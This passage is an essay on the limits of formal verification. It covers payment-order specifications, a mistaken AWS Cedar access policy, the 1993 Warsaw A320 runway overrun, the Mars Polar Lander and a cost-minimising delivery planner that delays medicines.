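The only item on the list is an input, so a program that meets this specification cannot output anything. Nobody had to imagine what a program might send, or why. A proof can similarly rule out a whole class of actions, such as opening a network connection, and with it every method that depends on those actions. This is the best reply to the worry that a program proved correct might use a method nobody anticipated.

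Most useful programs have to output something, so their specifications need rules about which sequences of events are acceptable. Suppose a program receives approvals for invoices and sends payments. Its specification might require that whenever an event is pay(k, s), a payment of s pounds for invoice k:

1. some earlier event is approve(k, s), and
2. no earlier event is a payment for invoice k.

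A proof of this rule covers every run of the program, however long:

| Events in order | Does the rule allow them? |
|---|---|
| approve(17, 500), pay(17, 500) | Yes |
| pay(17, 500), approve(17, 500) | No, because the payment comes before the approval |
| approve(17, 500), pay(17, 500), pay(17, 500) | No, because the program pays twice |
| approve(18, 900), pay(18, 900), where the supplier of invoice 18 does not exist | Yes |
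| No events | Yes |

Paying the invoice from the non-existent supplier is a permitted action that causes harm. The payment looks like any other in the list of events, so no rule about the order of events can exclude it. The company could add the supplier's name to each event and require the name to be in a register. That rule would exclude this payment, but it would allow payments to any fraudster who got into the register.

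The last row shows that a program can obey every prohibition by doing nothing. Someone who wants approved invoices to be paid has to require that separately. The rule also covers only the events of a single running program. If the company runs two copies and sends every approval to both, each copy pays once and obeys the rule, but the supplier receives the money twice.

Messages are harder to restrict than payments. A rule can limit a program to sending one report a week to one manager, but the report may persuade the manager to do something the program has no permission to do. A specification could fix the report's exact wording or require the program to fill in a form, but that would work only for content like sales figures, not for advice.

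### A verified engine with a mistaken policy

Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a language for rules about who may do what. An application such as a shared to-do list can ask Cedar's engine about each request before carrying it out. *Cedar* (2024) explains that AWS modelled the language in Lean, proved important properties of the design there, and wrote the engine itself in Rust. De Moura cites AWS's verification of the engine as an example of companies using Lean in production. Suppose the engine matches the model in every detail.

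A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it. So the engine denies any request that no rule covers.

A company hires outside auditors to examine its supplier contracts, which it keeps in a folder called "finance". An administrator writes this rule:

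```
permit (
  principal in Group::"auditors",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"finance"
);
```

The administrator has forgotten that the finance folder also contains everyone's salaries. When an auditor asks to read the salary file, the permit rule applies, no forbid rule does, and the engine allows the request. Every theorem about the engine still holds, and its specification is also right, because the engine is meant to enforce whatever policy it receives. The verified engine will enforce the administrator's mistake every time, whereas a faulty one might have refused the request by accident.

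Cedar has tools for finding mistakes in policies. Each application has a schema, which *AutoCedar* (2026) describes as fixing the vocabulary that policies may use. A validator checks each policy against the schema, so it would catch a misspelled action. But it would accept the auditors' rule, because that rule uses only actions and entity types that the schema defines.

Another tool compares two sets of policies by having an automated prover search for a request that one set allows and the other does not. If the prover proves there is none, the two sets grant the same permissions. This helps when someone tidies up old policies, but if the old policies let auditors see salaries, the new ones will too. The administrator could instead compare the rule with a second one that covers only the contracts, and the prover would then find a request for the salary file. But an administrator who thought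 to write the second rule would probably have noticed the mistake already.

Some mistakes depend on details of the engine that few administrators know. Suppose the company forbids access to anyone whose contract has ended, but one former auditor's record has no end date. Applying the forbid rule to this person causes an error. The engine ignores rules that cause errors, so the former auditor can still read the folder. The validator can help prevent this, but only if the schema correctly describes which records may lack an end date.

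In *AutoCedar*, AI agents write the policies under a verifier's guidance. People who use such agents have to check the policy as carefully as they would a program, because the proof about the engine holds for any policy the agents write, including a wrong one.

### A program that drives a device

Once a program controls a machine, its outputs can injure people, and nobody can take back a command after the program sends it. A proof can still show that the program sends only certain commands, and only under certain conditions. Those conditions usually refer to sensor readings, which are only evidence of what is happening outside the program.

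On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its braking software apparently did what its designers had specified, though no AI system had written it and nobody had formally verified it. *Software Engineering* (section 11.2) reports that the control system had no errors, and Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, lists the accident as a specification problem.

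An aircraft has to slow down quickly after landing, but some of its braking systems are dangerous in the air. Reverse thrust directs engine power forwards, which would be catastrophic in flight. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. The A320's software therefore waited for signs that the aircraft had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions:

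| System | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both main landing-gear legs carry enough weight to compress them (at least 6,300 kg each), or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Both main legs carry enough weight to compress them |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs reach 80% of a calculated reference speed |

The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. They also expected a crosswind, so they landed with the aircraft banked to the right, but they had a strong tailwind and the runway was flooded. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reverse thrust became available only when the left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90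 metres beyond it. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose wheel came down, at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of about 58.8 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes (6.3 per leg) needed to compress both main legs. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had to wait about four seconds before it could brake properly. The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel spin-up, wasn't met either, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water.

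The software followed its rule for reverse thrust throughout the nine seconds. If someone had proved beforehand that reverse thrust never starts unless both landing gear legs are compressed, the proof would have been valid and the aircraft would still have hit the embankment. The designers had chosen compressed legs as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and had not provided for an aircraft rolling along the runway with most of its weight still on its wings. To prove that the aircraft would stop in time, they would have needed a model of the world that included wind, water and worn tyres.

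The software was only one of several causes. The Main Commission named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause, but added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. It also found that the crew could still have climbed away instead of continuing to land. Leyman calculated that any one of three changes would have let the aircraft stop within the runway: a rule that required only one main leg and the nose wheel to be on the ground, a lower speed, or tyres that gripped. He thought it pointless to single out one cause.

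The pilots could not override the software, and the Main Commission recommended that Airbus consider letting crews use spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency regardless of the sensor readings. An override would protect against situations the designers had left out, but it would also let a crew start reverse thrust in the air by mistake. With the override, verifiers could no longer prove that the software prevents this mistake.

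After the accident, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, and found that this helped identify ambiguities and omissions. Writing a formal specification can be useful even without a proof, because it gives people a precise rule to question, though they still have to think to ask what happens when only one landing gear leg has touched down.

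The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Leveson, the sensors in the lander's legs most likely gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software took it for a landing. Engineers knew about this signal, but the software requirements didn't describe it.

### A program that searches for plans

In Warsaw and on Mars, the programs followed fixed rules in conditions their designers had not provided for. A planner searches for a way to reach a goal, so it can find such conditions by itself.

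Suppose a company has to deliver a spare part by tomorrow morning. It has a planner that receives a model, which lists the available steps and their prices, and returns the cheapest plan. If M is the set of plans that the model allows, the planner has a proof that for every model, the plan p that it returns belongs to M and satisfies:

for every plan q in M, cost(p) ≤ cost(q)

For this delivery, the model allows three plans:

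| Plan | Prices in the model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a van | Rental 5, driver 4 | 9 |
| Book a courier | Fee 7 | 7 |
| Redirect a van that is already on the road | Redirection 0, extra driving 4 | 4 |

The planner returns the plan that costs 4. This plan redirects a van carrying medicines to a clinic, so they won't arrive today. Nobody had put a price on such a delay, because the dispatchers who wrote the model had only ever redirected empty vans, which costs nothing. The model doesn't record what a van is carrying. If the late medicines cost the company 20, the plan really costs 24. The courier would have been the cheapest choice if redirecting the van had been priced at anything above 3.

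The proof still holds, since 4 is less than 7 and 9. The specification also matches what its writers intended, because they wanted the cheapest plan in whatever model they supplied. But the company has delivered its part in a way that nobody responsible foresaw. The proof limited the program's output to the best plan in the model, and that plan included the unforeseen method.

This didn't require an author with aims of its own, since a planner written by a careful person would return the same plan. It also didn't require a permissive specification, since only one plan costs 4 and the program had to return it. Proving that the answer was unique would not have changed the output.

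A less capable planner that stopped at the first plan costing less than 8 might have been safer, because it could have booked the courier. Searching for the lowest total also makes a planner more likely to choose a plan whose cost the model understates by mistake. Suppose there are 10,000 plans, and ten of them use a step that the model wrongly lists as free. A random pick would be one of those ten once in 1,000 times, but a planner that always finds the lowest total will choose one of them whenever the missing price is large enough to put it ahead of the other plans.

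A fixed program, by contrast, might book a courier if one is available and otherwise rent a van. Anyone who reads the program before using it will see that these are its only two means of delivery. It may use an unfamiliar algorithm to compare couriers' prices, but it cannot redirect a van. This advantage shrinks as programs grow, because few people will read 100,000 lines to find every action a program can take.

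Reading the planner's code is less informative, because it contains only a procedure for combining steps and comparing totals. The steps are in the model, and even someone who reads all of it sees them only one at a time. With 20 possible steps, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten steps. The company can still have people review each plan before carrying it out, so that the plan is again an answer they can reject. A dispatcher might well ask what the redirected van was carrying. But reviewing plans takes time, and a company that makes thousands of deliveries a day will be tempted to send them straight to the drivers.

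Ruling out classes of action works for planners too. The company could require a proof that no plan redirects a van. The planner would then return the courier at 7, but the company would also lose the harmless plans that redirect empty vans.

To keep those plans, the company might instead forbid any plan that delays another customer's order. This rule is closer to what the company wants, but the planner cannot apply it because its model doesn't record what vans are carrying, so it cannot tell when redirecting a van delays an order. People can prove that the program never takes a particular step by using only the program and its list of steps, but to prove that it never has a particular consequence, they need a model that includes that consequence, as McCarthy did for the safe landing of aircraft.

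The remaining steps can also do harm in combination. A planner allowed only to book couriers could book every courier in town on the morning a hospital needs one. The company could shorten the list of allowed steps until people can check every combination. With two steps and plans of at most three steps, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 plans, which someone could read in a few minutes. But a planner this limited is almost as predictable as a fixed program, so the company has little reason to use a planner.
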